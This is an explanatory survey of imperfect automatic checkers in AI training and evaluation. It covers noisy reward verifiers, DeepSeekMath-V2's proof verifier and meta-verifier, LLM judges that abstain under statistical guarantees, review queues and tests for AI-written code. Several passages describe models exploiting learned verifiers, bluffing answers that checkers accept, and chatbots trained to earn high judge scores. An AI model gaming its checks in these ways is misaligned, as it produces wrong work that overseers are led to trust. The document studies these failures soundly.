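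It isn't obvious why the weights help, because the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers is still 1, as with ordinary rewards, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average direction of training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the practical effect to details of training in small batches with limits on each adjustment. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

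If a checker's rejections are certain but its acceptances aren't, as with program tests whose correct outputs are known, training can rely on failures alone, with a reward of −1 for rejected answers and 0 for accepted ones. Cai and colleagues' weights reduce to these values when the false-rejection rate is zero. This avoids directly rewarding wrong answers that the checker accepts, but it doesn't stop them from becoming more common. In the example with 20% correct answers and 5% accepted mistakes, eliminating the other 75% leaves the same mixture of 80% correct answers and 20% mistakes, even though the mistakes never received a positive reward.

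The program could also discard answers that the checker can't decide. With three acceptances, three rejections and two timeouts, the average reward would be 3/6 instead of 3/8, and the timeouts would have no direct effect on the model. But training would then put no pressure on the model to write answers that a checker can decide.

Finally, the program can reward the model for saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3. With a perfect checker, attempting an answer earns more on average than saying "I don't know" only if the model has more than a 30% chance of being right.

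An imperfect checker moves this threshold. If *p* is now the chance of being right and *b* is the payment for admitting ignorance, an answer earns *f* + J*p* on average. Answering therefore pays more when

p > (b − f) / J.

With a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7 and the threshold falls from 30% to about 14%. If the checker accepts more than 30% of wrong answers, guessing earns a higher expected reward than abstaining, even when the model has no chance of being right.

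The relevant *f* is the acceptance rate of the best bluff the model can find, which may be much higher than the average for wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' specially trained checker accepted one kind of deceptive answer 35% of the time. A reward of 0.3 for honesty would be lower than the expected reward for that bluff.

Raising the reward for declining to answer can also keep a model from improving. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal sums initially answered about 20% correctly. With a perfect checker and a reward of 0.3 for declining, they would have received more reward by declining every sum than by trying, and might never have reached 90%.

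## DeepSeekMath-V2: proof grading without human annotators

Comparing final answers is little help in grading a proof, because the conclusion is known in advance and the argument for it may still be wrong. Lean can check the argument, but only after someone has translated it into Lean's formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, grades proofs written in ordinary language and uses the grades to train a model that writes proofs. Human experts graded the proofs for the early rounds of training. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an automatic procedure did all the grading in the last two rounds.

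### Training a grader, and a second model to check it

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write and revise proofs, and asked experts to score a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. They then trained another language model, the verifier, to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was one minus the size of its error, so it received a reward of 0.5 for predicting 0.5 when the expert's score was 0.

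This reward doesn't penalize a verifier for inventing faults, as long as its score is right. If an expert gives a proof 0 because it divides by a number that could be zero, a verifier that also gives 0 but faults a sound induction step earns full reward. To fix this, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

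Verifiers reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons often enough to justify the extra model. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 888 proofs of university-level problems that experts had already checked. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed with the experts for only 55%.

However, the 0.96 comes from the meta-verifier itself, and it covers only invented faults. The meta-verifier is instructed to approve the fault analysis whenever the verifier reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A verifier that marked every proof as perfect could therefore get the top rating. Expert scores penalise this behaviour on the proofs that have them, but nothing penalises it on new proofs without an expert score.

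The proof writer's reward depends on the same two models. The writer also grades its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. That mark is high if the writer's grade matches the verifier's and any faults it reports are real.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Writer's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Perfect | 1.00 |
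| Fatally flawed | 0 | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | Perfect | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | Perfect | 1.00 |

Admitting a fault in a proof increases the writer's reward if the verifier detects the fault, but reduces it by 0.24 if the verifier misses it. Training can therefore teach the writer to exploit the verifier, as happened with other learned checkers.

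### The labelling rule

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several machine-written analyses of each proof to review, then automated the review as well:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault *m* times, and a majority of these checks decides whether the analysis is confirmed.
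3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
4. If none of the analyses has a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Shao and colleagues don't give their values for *n*, *m* and *k*. The examples below use invented proofs, with eight analyses (*n*), five checks (*m*) and a minimum of two confirmed analyses (*k*).

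One proof relies on n² + n + 41 being prime for every natural number n. Five analyses identify the counterexample n = 40, which gives 41², and score the proof 0. The meta-verifier confirms all five analyses, so the proof's final score is 0.

Another proof shows by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Seven analyses report no errors. The eighth scores the proof 0.5 for supposedly omitting the case n = 1, which is in the opening line. Four of the five checks reject this complaint, so the proof gets a 1.

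A long geometry proof assumes that a certain point lies inside a triangle, but for some triangles it lies outside. Only one analysis reports this error and gives the proof a 0, and all five checks confirm the error. One confirmed analysis is too few for a 0, but the confirmed error rules out a 1, so the proof's score remains undecided.

Taken literally, the rule can also leave a proof undecided because of one mistaken analysis. Suppose three analyses give 0.5 for a real but minor gap, and a fourth gives 0 for a fault that doesn't exist. The lowest score, 0, can't be assigned because no analysis that gave it is confirmed. The proof can't get a 1 either, because the minor gap is real.

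### What discarding does to the training data

Shao and colleagues write that in the last two rounds the pipeline "replaced human annotation entirely". That would be false if experts had still been labelling the undecided proofs, so the developers probably discarded those proofs. The paper doesn't confirm this or report how many proofs were undecided.

Cost would explain the choice. For a set of olympiad solutions written by language models, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, report that experts needed an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review the grading. At that rate, 10,000 undecided proofs would take about 25,500 hours. (*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a different way to avoid human labelling, in which a model writes each proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean, and Lean's verdicts supply the labels.)

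The effect of discarding depends on how hard the faults are to find. The table shows the results of applying the rule to 1,000 flawed proofs of each kind, with eight analyses per proof and a minimum of two confirmed ones. The results are calculated on the assumption that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and no analysis reports a fault that doesn't exist.

| Chance that one analysis finds the fault | Labelled flawed | Undecided | Labelled correct |
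|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 965 | 31 | 4 |
| 10% | 187 | 383 | 430 |
| 2% | 10 | 139 | 851 |

Nearly all proofs with easily found faults get the right label. When an analysis has only a 10% chance of finding the fault, the rule labels 430 of 1,000 proofs "correct" and 187 "flawed", and leaves 383 undecided. If the developers discard the undecided proofs, most of the remaining proofs of this kind are labelled "correct", so the next verifier learns that such faults are usually acceptable. If experts labelled the undecided proofs instead, 570 of the 1,000 would have the right label.

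Experts who see only undecided proofs miss most of the hardest faults, because the rule gives those proofs a 1. In the 2% row, this happens to 851 of 1,000 flawed proofs. Running more analyses shifts the problem to faults that are harder to find. With 64 analyses, the rule correctly labels 99% of flawed proofs when each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the fault. When that chance is only 2%, the rule still gives 27% of them a 1 and leaves another 36% undecided.

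Kong and colleagues provide some evidence that undecided proofs can help train a verifier, as long as the training data also include enough correct proofs. They had a model check each proof several times, picked proofs on which its verdicts disagreed, and paid experts to label them. Most turned out to be flawed. Training a verifier on these extra labels raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 72% to 80%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 66% to 57%. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples then raised acceptance of valid proofs to 81% and lowered detection of invalid ones to 77%. The test set had only 94 proofs, so some of these changes amount to a handful of proofs.

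### What the quality checks leave open

Shao and colleagues support the automatic labels with one sentence, which says that quality checks found the labels aligned well with expert judgments. They don't report how many labels experts checked, how often the experts agreed with them, or how they chose the sample. The sampling matters because experts can find false acceptances only by checking proofs labeled 1.

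*ProofVerifier* (2026), another project that labels proofs with language models, gives more detail. Its developers compared the labels with human judgments separately for each source of proofs and rejected sources with too little agreement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's proofs of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, people agreed with 62% of the labels, so the developers rejected the batch. For GPT-5-mini's proofs of problems from another collection, people agreed with all 27 labels, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

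Experts also disagree with one another. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two annotators grade 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, closer agreement than any of 20 language models achieved. Two experts would probably agree more often on DeepSeek's three-level scale, but "aligned well" means little unless we know how closely the experts agreed with each other.

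### What 64 analyses can and can't find

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek's system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

If each analysis has an independent chance *q* of finding a fault, all 64 miss it with probability (1 − q)⁶⁴. For q = 10% this is 0.1%, so 64 analyses together almost always find a fault that a single analysis usually misses. For q = 1% it is 53%, and reducing it to 0.1% would take almost 700 analyses. For q = 0 it is 100%, however many analyses the system writes.

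An average detection rate can hide such blind spots. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding any given fault of one kind and no chance of finding faults of another kind, and the two kinds are equally common. The average detection rate is 10%. If that rate applied to every fault, only about one in a thousand would escape 64 analyses, but in this case half of them will. DeepSeek's system is at some risk of this because the same model writes the proofs and all 64 analyses. If it misapplies a theorem in a proof, it may repeat the mistake in every analysis.

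How a system combines the analyses also matters. Pandit and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-20B check each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning and took a majority vote, which hardly improved on a single check. Letting it reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. This result doesn't count against DeepSeek's labelling rule, under which a fault that only a minority of analyses report can stand if it is confirmed. A majority vote will almost always miss a fault that one analysis in ten finds. But Shao and colleagues scored some of their experiments by majority vote of their own verifier, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, so those results are weak evidence.

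### The price of unanimity

Requiring every analysis to approve a proof also blocks correct proofs. If each analysis raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a correct proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off in a system that follows DeepSeek's design but uses two differently trained verifiers, each giving eight judgments. It tests several rules on 300 proofs, most of them difficult cases, and treats the verdicts of a jury of three other language models as correct.

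| Judgments in favour needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The unanimous rule suits the system because a rejected proof goes back for revision, so a false rejection usually only causes delay, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. False rejections would do more harm in a labelling pipeline, because the next verifier would train on them.

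Using different verifiers helped more than the number of judgments would suggest. One strict verifier accepted eight wrong proofs in all of its judgments. Eight judgments from the other strict verifier caught six of them, while eight from a third, more lenient verifier caught only two. The two wrong proofs that both strict verifiers missed also got full marks from the lenient one, so each passed all 24 judgments. The jury deducted a single point from one for a minor formality, but gave the other 0 out of 7 because a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

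The jury can also miss errors. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points. Its own verifiers and the jury had both estimated about 32, and both had given too much credit on the same two problems.

A panel that must be unanimous can also fail when one member gives no verdict. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that worked on an open problem for 186 hours and accepted a proof only if three language models approved it. In 10 of 12 verification attempts, one model returned an unreadable answer or a technical error, which the program counted as a rejection. Even a correct proof would have failed in those attempts, and the program reported no error. Dropping the unanimity requirement would also have been unsafe, because one model approved three supposed solutions to the open problem, all of which another model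 rejected.

### How the results compare with expert judgment

Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the final contest proofs. The system fully solved five of six problems from IMO 2025 and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, it fully solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Each of the 20 fully solved problems had a proof that passed all 64 analyses.

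This is good evidence that the training worked, and it would be surprising if most of the automatic labels had been wrong. It is weaker evidence of how often a proof that passes all 64 analyses is wrong. Shao and colleagues report only that the model "typically" identified the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. Even if exactly 20 proofs passed and all were correct, the error rate among passing proofs could still be as high as 14%.

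Hard2Verify tests verifiers on proofs from other models. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Fifty-two annotators spent more than 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, poorly justified or based on an earlier mistake.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
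|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. One open model, for instance, approved a step whose general claim was proved for only one value. GPT-5 did better on whole solutions, rejecting 94% of the flawed ones, but when asked to find the first wrong step, it was right only 63% of the time.

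Pandit and colleagues did not test DeepSeekMath-V2, and the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can still be too lenient. On Kong and colleagues' university-level proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. Those proofs were unusually hard to judge, because the developers had removed the ones on which a verifier's repeated verdicts were clear. A labelling pipeline that discards its undecided cases keeps the clear ones instead, so the same verifier would look better on the proofs that remain.

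## Language-model judges that may decline to judge

Chatbot developers need to know which of two answers people would prefer, a question that has no proof or answer key. Paying people to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs is slow, so developers often ask a language model to judge instead. Some judges also decide whether a single factual answer is correct.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a judge abstain when its confidence is low and puts a statistical limit on how often it disagrees with people in the cases it decides. The method needs a measure of confidence, a set of comparisons labelled by people, and a rule for setting the confidence threshold.

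### Measuring a judge's confidence

The simplest measure of a judge's confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict. Jung and colleagues found that this probability is usually too high. On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

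Jung and colleagues instead simulate several human annotators. They show the model up to five comparisons with one person's choices, then ask what that person would choose in a new comparison. They repeat this for up to five people and average the probabilities. For example, if the simulated annotators prefer answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.75.

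This reduced the average gap on AlpacaEval from 22 points to about 10. The gap still fell to 11 points with random choices in place of the annotators', so imitating real people accounted for little of the improvement. Most of it probably came from averaging several runs with different examples. The real choices helped more on TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, where the gap was 4 points with them and 8 with random choices.

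### Choosing the threshold

Let α be the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and let the judge decide a comparison only if its confidence is at least λ. The guarantee is that

P(the verdict matches the human preference | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ covers bad luck in the labelled comparisons, which researchers call the *calibration set*. An unlucky set can make the judge look better than it is. If several people labelled a comparison, the majority's choice counts as the human preference.

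The procedure for finding λ has four steps:

1. Start with a very high threshold and select the calibration comparisons on which the judge is at least that confident.
2. Count these comparisons (*n*) and the judge's disagreements with people among them (*k*).
3. Find the highest true disagreement rate at which *k* or fewer disagreements in *n* comparisons would still have a probability of at least δ. This rate is the upper bound.
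4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The following example has invented results for 500 labelled comparisons, with α = 20% and δ = 10%.

| Threshold | Comparisons decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 24 | 12.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 68 | 17.0% | 19.7% |
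| 0.75 | 450 | 81 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

If the true disagreement rate were 20%, the chance of seeing 68 or fewer disagreements in 400 comparisons would be about 7%. This is below 10%, so the threshold of 0.80 passes. The chance of 81 or fewer in 450 would be about 16%, so 0.75 fails even though the observed rate is only 18%. The judge will use 0.80 and abstain on the comparison with a confidence of 0.75.

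Testing many thresholds could make it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, but stopping at the first failure prevents this. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the highest bad threshold on its list passes the test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

### What 80% agreement leaves undecided and wrong

In the example, the judge decides 400 of 500 comparisons, a coverage of 80%. If a company then uses the judge on 100,000 comparisons, the judge will decide about 80,000 and leave about 20,000 undecided. People would need about 3,300 hours to review those at ten minutes each.

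Under the guarantee, the judge can also disagree with people on up to 20% of the 80,000 cases it decides, or 16,000. None of these goes to human review, so even if reviewers settled every undecided case correctly, as many as 16% of the final verdicts could still differ from what people prefer.

Whether this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer comparing two chatbots can tolerate many scattered disagreements, which shrink the measured gap between the chatbots but rarely change which one wins. If the judge consistently favours longer answers, the disagreements add up and the wrong chatbot may win. A company that uses each verdict to choose a reply to a customer may send the worse reply in up to 16,000 cases.

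### From cheap judges to stronger ones

Jung and colleagues reduce costs with a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge evaluates every comparison and passes on only those on which it abstains. The judges are, in order, Mistral-7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo also abstains, the comparison remains undecided.

Each judge is calibrated on the cases that the cheaper judges declined, since these are harder than average. With three judges, each calibration is allowed a failure probability of δ/3, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. If every judge's disagreement rate is at most α, the combined rate is too, because it is a weighted average of the three.

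Chatbot Arena is a collection of real conversations in which users chose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63.2% of the comparisons, and only 17.5% of its verdicts came from GPT-4-turbo. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

This reliability depended on the upper bound. On TL;DR, with a target of 90%, the researchers also chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone. That method met the target in only 47.5% of the splits, compared with 90.8% for the cascade with the bound, at similar coverage (57.7% and 55.7%).

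The cascade saves money only if it uses few simulated annotators. With one per judge, it cost about a third less than running GPT-4-turbo once on every comparison. With five, it cost nearly three times as much as running GPT-4-turbo, and coverage rose by only 2.3 percentage points. All three models are now several generations old, but the calibration works the same way for newer ones. A better judge should decide more cases at the same target.

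### Judging both orders, with a guarantee on average

Many judges are influenced by the order in which the answers appear. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore run the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and average the probabilities. Suppose the judge prefers answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, but only 0.3 when A comes second. The average *p* is 0.6. SCOPE then computes an uncertainty score,

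−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is highest at p = 0.5. Here it is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the judge will probably abstain. If the probability had been 0.9 in both orders, the score would have been 0.33.

In all six comparisons, which covered two small judges on three datasets, this score separated correct from incorrect verdicts better than simulated annotators did. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

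SCOPE's calibration rule is also less strict than Jung and colleagues' bound. The number of disagreements in the calibration set must be at least one below α times the number of comparisons decided. With 400 decided comparisons and α = 20%, SCOPE allows 79 disagreements, while Jung and colleagues' bound allows 69 at δ = 10%. SCOPE would accept the threshold of 0.75 in the earlier example, since 81 disagreements are below its limit of 89.

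Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, using half for calibration. The table shows SCOPE's coverage with disagreement limited to 10%.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama-3.1-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 58.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 93.5% |

The average disagreement rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all six cases. With a limit of 5%, coverage on MT-Bench fell to 1.8% for the smaller judge and 7.2% for the larger one. These figures exclude ties, so they cover only comparisons in which people had a preference.

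The less strict rule comes with a weaker guarantee. SCOPE limits the disagreement rate *on average* over the calibration sets that a company might have drawn. Suppose the limit is 10%, and half of these sets would lead to 7% disagreement and half to 13%, with the same coverage. The average is 10%, so the guarantee holds, but half of the companies would exceed the limit. Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds *with high probability*, which at δ = 10% means that at least nine in ten calibration sets keep the rate within the limit. SCOPE's averages are so close to 10% that many individual splits probably exceeded it.

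Someone who recalibrates for each of many small evaluations may be satisfied with a guarantee that holds on average. A company that calibrates once and uses the judge for a year has more reason to accept lower coverage to get the stronger guarantee.

### Searching the web before abstaining

A language model that judges factual answers may abstain because it lacks the relevant fact, and a web search costs far less than a human reviewer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the model first evaluates the answer without searching. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the system searches the web and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the model judges the answer again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

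The researchers tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows how many answers one judge, Qwen3-8B, decided with an error limit of 20%. The answers came from Qwen3-8B itself and from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Dataset | Qwen answers, memory only | Qwen answers, with search | Llama answers, memory only | Llama answers, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
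| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every test. With a limit of 5%, the same judge decided 12% to 17% of the TriviaQA answers and at most 1% of the others, even with search. Search results increased the judge's uncertainty in 14% to 29% of cases.

Two details weaken these results. For the main results, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, marked answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers, so the measured error is disagreement with that model. The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches up to a million pairs for the one with the highest coverage, which makes a bad pair more likely to pass by chance. Badshah and colleagues also report a variant that corrects for this by dividing δ by the number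 of pairs.

### Panels of judges and lists of candidates

In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) use three judges and accept a verdict only if a majority are confident in the same answer. They collected human preferences for 1,800 pairs of replies in emotional-support conversations, social chats and reading-comprehension dialogues.

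Unlike SCOPE's limit, their 10% limit applies to wrong verdicts as a share of *all* cases, as does the soundness figure for Amazon's chatbot checks. A judge can therefore meet it just by abstaining often. Dividing the number of wrong verdicts by the number of pairs decided gives the selective error rate, which the table shows for a panel of three copies of the same model with different prompts.

| Conversations | Pairs decided | Wrong, as a share of all pairs | Wrong, as a share of decided pairs |
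|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 97.3% | 9.8% | about 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 56.6% | 8.2% | about 14% |
| Social chats | 49.5% | 9.7% | about 20% |

Panels of different models raise a further problem because the models' scores have different ranges. One model may need a threshold of 0.05 and another 0.20. If both use 0.20, the model with the narrower range almost always abstains. Setting each threshold separately and then taking a vote doesn't work either, because this calibrates the judges individually and not as a panel. In the reading-comprehension dialogues, it produced wrong verdicts on 15.4% of all pairs, well above the limit.

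Cheng and colleagues solve this by keeping the ratio between the individual thresholds and calibrating a single multiplier for the whole panel. On the social chats, this raised coverage to 46.2%, from 36.4% with a shared threshold. The panel of identical models still did slightly better, at 49.5%.

When a judge has to pick the best of 20 answers, its probability is spread so thinly that higher confidence may no longer mean better agreement with people. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a higher confidence threshold went with lower agreement, where 0 means never and about 0.5 is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20.

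Their method first makes a shortlist. For each calibration case, it records where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. With 99 cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the shortlist's length is the 90th smallest of these ranks. If that rank is 3, the judge's top three answers contain the human choice at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains, using a threshold calibrated the same way as Jung and colleagues'.

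If the shortlist omits the human choice with probability at most α, and the judge picks wrongly from a shortlist that includes it with probability at most ε, the judge agrees with the human choice in at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) of the cases it decides. If α and ε are both 10%, this is 81%. The bound assumes that the shortlist omits the human choice no more often when the judge is confident than when it isn't. Li and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with 5, 10 and 20 candidates. They report higher coverage than with a single threshold, and their measure of disorder stayed at or below 0.08 in both stages.

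### Subgroups and changes in the data

All these guarantees apply to the decided cases as a whole. Suppose 8,000 of the 80,000 decided comparisons are about medicine, and the judge disagrees with people on half of them. If it disagrees on 12% of the other 72,000, the total is 12,640 disagreements, or 15.8%. The judge meets its 20% limit even though its medical verdicts are no better than chance. Replacing an average guarantee with a high-probability one doesn't help, because both limit only the overall disagreement rate.

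A company could calibrate the judge separately for medical questions. To show that disagreement is at most 5%, with δ = 10%, it would need at least 45 labelled medical comparisons that the judge decides, even if the judge agreed with every label. It would also have to know in advance which groups to check.

The guarantees also assume that the calibration cases and the later cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. This assumption fails if users start asking different questions or a new chatbot writes the answers.

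Some ordinary changes seem to do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of the splits, although coverage was 55% rather than 63%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches on two datasets after about three months. Fewer than half of the pages matched the originals, but the error rate stayed within the limit and coverage changed by at most six percentage points.

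These tests don't cover a chatbot that has learned to get high scores from the judge. Training can make the judge's confident mistakes more common, as in the reward-hacking runs, and a calibration set from before the training would contain few of them.

Cheng and colleagues propose monitoring the judges' thresholds over a rolling window of recent cases and recalibrating when they drift too far. Recalibration takes little computing time because it doesn't retrain the judges, but it requires new human labels. At ten minutes each, 500 labels take 83 hours. The labeled cases have to be a random sample of all cases, because the review queue contains none of the judges' confident mistakes.

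### Nobody at the end of the queue

This research covers little of what happens after a judge abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sends undecided cases to "human review" but, according to a footnote, does not implement it, so these cases drop out of the evaluation. Cheng and colleagues describe the review workflow as an open problem. Their panel of different models left about 54% of the social chats undecided, and their error measure does not penalize those abstentions.

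Jung and colleagues provide some evidence of how hard the undecided cases are for people. They collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority when the judge had decided the case, and 81.5% when it had abstained. This suggests that the judge tends to abstain on cases that people also find harder. It also means that a single reviewer, unlike the infallible one in Chow's rule, would disagree with the majority in about 18% of the undecided cases, or about 3,700 of 20,000. Assigning three reviewers to each case would make the verdicts more reliable but take 10,000 hours instead of 3,300.

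*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes a system in which a small model answers first, a larger model takes over if confidence is low, and a human expert handles cases that are still uncertain. The system also adjusts its rules using the expert's feedback. The paper reports higher accuracy than single models in most cases, at lower cost, on five sets of general and medical exam questions. The abstract mentions no human participants. Because such questions have answer keys, a program could play the expert by looking up the answers, and this simulated expert would always be correct and available.

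### Ranking cases by what a review can change

If reviewers can't get through the whole queue, the usual choice is to start with the cases most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a review is worth little if the reviewer can't fix the problem. They rank answers by

review value = r × c × h / q,

where *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is the harm it would do and *q* is the cost of the review.

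Suppose one answer may contain a wrong number that a reviewer can correct from the cited table, and another may overstate the scope of a scientific finding. Park and colleagues assign c = 1 and h = 1 to the wrong number, and c = 0.09 and h = 2 to the overstated finding. If both answers cost the same to review, checking a number with a 50% risk of being wrong has a value of 0.5 (0.5 × 1 × 1), while checking a finding with a 90% risk of being overstated has a value of only about 0.16 (0.9 × 0.09 × 2). The reviewer therefore checks the number first.

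To test the formula, the researchers built 720 answers from public financial and scientific data, half of them with deliberate errors, and allowed time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found about 142 wrong answers on average, and ranking by review value found 144. But only about 43 in the risk-only queue were repairable, compared with 102 in the review-value queue. After repairs, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk-only queue and 71.6% with the review-value queue.

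Much of this difference follows from how Park and colleagues set up the test. They chose the values of *c* and *h* by hand for each type of error. They also used fixed rules, based largely on the type of error, to decide which answers were repairable. Under these rules, all wrong numbers were repairable, but no overstated findings or mistaken conclusions were. No human reviewers took part, so the test doesn't show which errors people can fix. Park and colleagues call it a diagnostic benchmark and acknowledge that the values of *c* and *h* are assumptions.

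The result also depends on the values of the two hand-set scores behind *c*. When the researchers raised both scores by 0.2 for every type of error, the advantage disappeared. Ranking by review value left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for the risk-only queue. With random changes of up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials.

A reviewer who can't correct an answer can still withhold it, but the main measure doesn't count that as a success. If it did, the two queues would be almost equal. With errors weighted by their assumed harm, the review-value queue would be worse, since it left 67% of the harm unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk-only queue. It sent reviewers many easily corrected numbers and, in the run with errors broken down by type, none of the overstated findings.

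The value of *c* should therefore depend on what reviewers are allowed to do and, for a judge of chatbot answers, on whether people agree. If five annotators split three to two, another opinion may change the recorded verdict without making it more reliable, and the reviewer's time may be better spent auditing the judge's verdicts.

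## Tests and reviewers for AI-written code

Programmers can settle many questions about a program by running it, whereas people may never agree on which of two chatbot answers is better. A *test* runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Software teams collect tests into *suites* and run them after each change. Most also ask a colleague to read the change before it joins the shared code. AI now writes changes faster than colleagues can read them, so tests and review programs do more of the checking.

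### How a test suite errs in both directions

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes one that returns "yes" whenever 4 divides the year. The test suite checks 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and all four tests pass. This is a false acceptance, because the function also returns "yes" for 1900 and 2100, which aren't leap years. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so users may not notice the bug for a long time. Checking which lines of code the tests run wouldn't reveal the bug either, because the function has only one line and every test runs it.

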